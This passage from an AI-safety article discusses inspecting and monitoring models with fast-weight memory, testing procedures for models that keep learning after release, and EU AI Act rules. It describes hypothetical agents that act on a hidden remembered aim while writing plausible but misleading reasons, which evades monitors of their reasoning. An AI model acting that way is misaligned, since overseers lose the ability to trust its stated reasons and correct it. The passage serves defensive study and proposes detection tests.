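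Training data for a reader for fast weights would be easier to collect than it was for Goel and colleagues, who had to fine-tune a separate adapter for each example. A TTT or Titans model produces a new set of weights every time it processes a text, so researchers could save thousands of snapshots with known contents. But a memory holds traces of many subjects at once, often from a single pass over each, so it would probably be harder to describe than an adapter trained on one behaviour. There appears to be no published attempt to train such a reader.

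### How notes compare

Written notes are much easier to inspect than a memory stored in weights, because a person can search them for "migration" or compare yesterday's version with today's. If notes are the only thing that passes from one episode to the next, everything the model carries over is in the text.

That text may still mislead an inspector. A summary can omit the condition attached to an instruction, or the fact that the user later withdrew it. A model may record a plausible reason for a decision instead of the real one. The notes may also be too long for anyone to read in full, and a keyword search can miss an aim that is worded unexpectedly. An inspector cannot tell from reading a note how strongly the model will act on it, and would have to test that by removing the note and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it, much as with a reset.

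One advantage of fast weights is that the update rule writes to them automatically, which gives the model less opportunity to decide what to record or leave out. On balance, though, a readable record with possible errors is far more useful for finding a goal the model has carried forward than a complete set of numbers that nobody can interpret.

### What monitoring of written reasoning would miss

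Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of an unwanted aim. An ordinary agent that deletes its KV cache between sessions has to keep any plan lasting several days in notes or other saved text, where a monitor might see it. Saved fast weights can also carry a plan between sessions, but they contain no text for a monitor to read.

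In the migration example, Tuesday's task might require the agent to create a table. If the memory returns Monday's instruction, the agent might write "I should continue the migration", and the monitor would notice. But the memory might only make the agent slightly more likely to choose the new server. The agent could then write "The new server has more free space" and create the table there. That reasoning may be true and look normal, but the agent would have chosen the old server if its memory had been reset.

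Waide and Lieck's X-Maze agent acted on remembered instructions within an episode without writing anything down. It is unknown whether a larger model would do the same while writing misleading reasons. That risk is inferred from the mechanism.

A monitor could run an agent on the same task twice, once with its saved memory and once with the memory reset. If the actions differ but the written reasons don't explain why, the memory may be influencing the agent in a way the text doesn't show. The monitor could then repeat the reset run with the reasoning from the first run supplied. If the agent now makes the same choice as in the first run, the effect passes through the text; otherwise, some of it probably comes directly from the memory.

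### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model before release and assume that users will get the same model. With a fast-weight memory, they test the slow weights and the initial fast weights, W0, but the model in use also depends on the inputs that have since updated its memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that many safety methods assume frozen weights. It predicts that learning after release will shift attention towards monitoring during use, limits on what the learning process can change, and analysis of failures.

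The problem is more serious when the memory is reset less often. If the memory returns to W0 after each session, every session starts from the model the developer tested. The developer still has to test long sessions, because the weights change within them, but this is similar to testing an ordinary model with a long context. If the memory persists for months, there are far too many possible histories to test, and each user has a different version of the model.

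No test can cover all of these versions, but a reasonable procedure could look like this:

1. Before release, run the model through representative histories. They should include long jobs on one subject, mixed work, cancelled instructions and text from untrusted sources. Save the complete state after each history.
2. Run the usual safety tests on each saved state and on a reset copy. Load a fresh copy of the state for every test, since the test itself would otherwise change the memory. Young had to do this because Qwen3.5 overwrites its state as it runs.
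3. Plant known aims in some of the histories and check how often the inspection tools find them. Include histories without such aims to measure false alarms.
4. In use, save snapshots at regular intervals, together with the log, the version of the slow weights and the update settings.
5. Decide in advance when to reset the memory, for example after a fixed number of sessions or when it passes to another user.
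6. Repeat a shorter set of tests on the current snapshot and a reset copy. If the results differ by more than an agreed amount, stop using that memory but keep it for analysis.

Regular snapshots also make it easier to find the cause of a problem. Suppose an agent behaves badly after 64 sessions, and the operator has a snapshot from the end of each one. The operator can test the snapshot from session 32, then session 16 or 48, and so on. Six tests will find the session where the behaviour first appeared, provided it didn't come and go. Replaying that session without particular passages could then narrow down the cause.

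The procedure has drawbacks. Snapshots and logs contain users' private information, and each extra test takes computing time. A reset removes useful knowledge along with any unwanted aim. Restoring an earlier snapshot loses less knowledge, but that snapshot may already contain the aim in a form the tests didn't detect.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after being placed on the market or put into service. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This is relevant to a model such as TTT-E2E, which trains on the text it generates.

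Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a system normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A provider can't list every set of fast weights that users might produce, but it could perhaps describe the update rule, the reset points and the range of performance found in testing. It's unclear how regulators would treat such a description, or whether a memory that resets after every session would count as continuing to learn.

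These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
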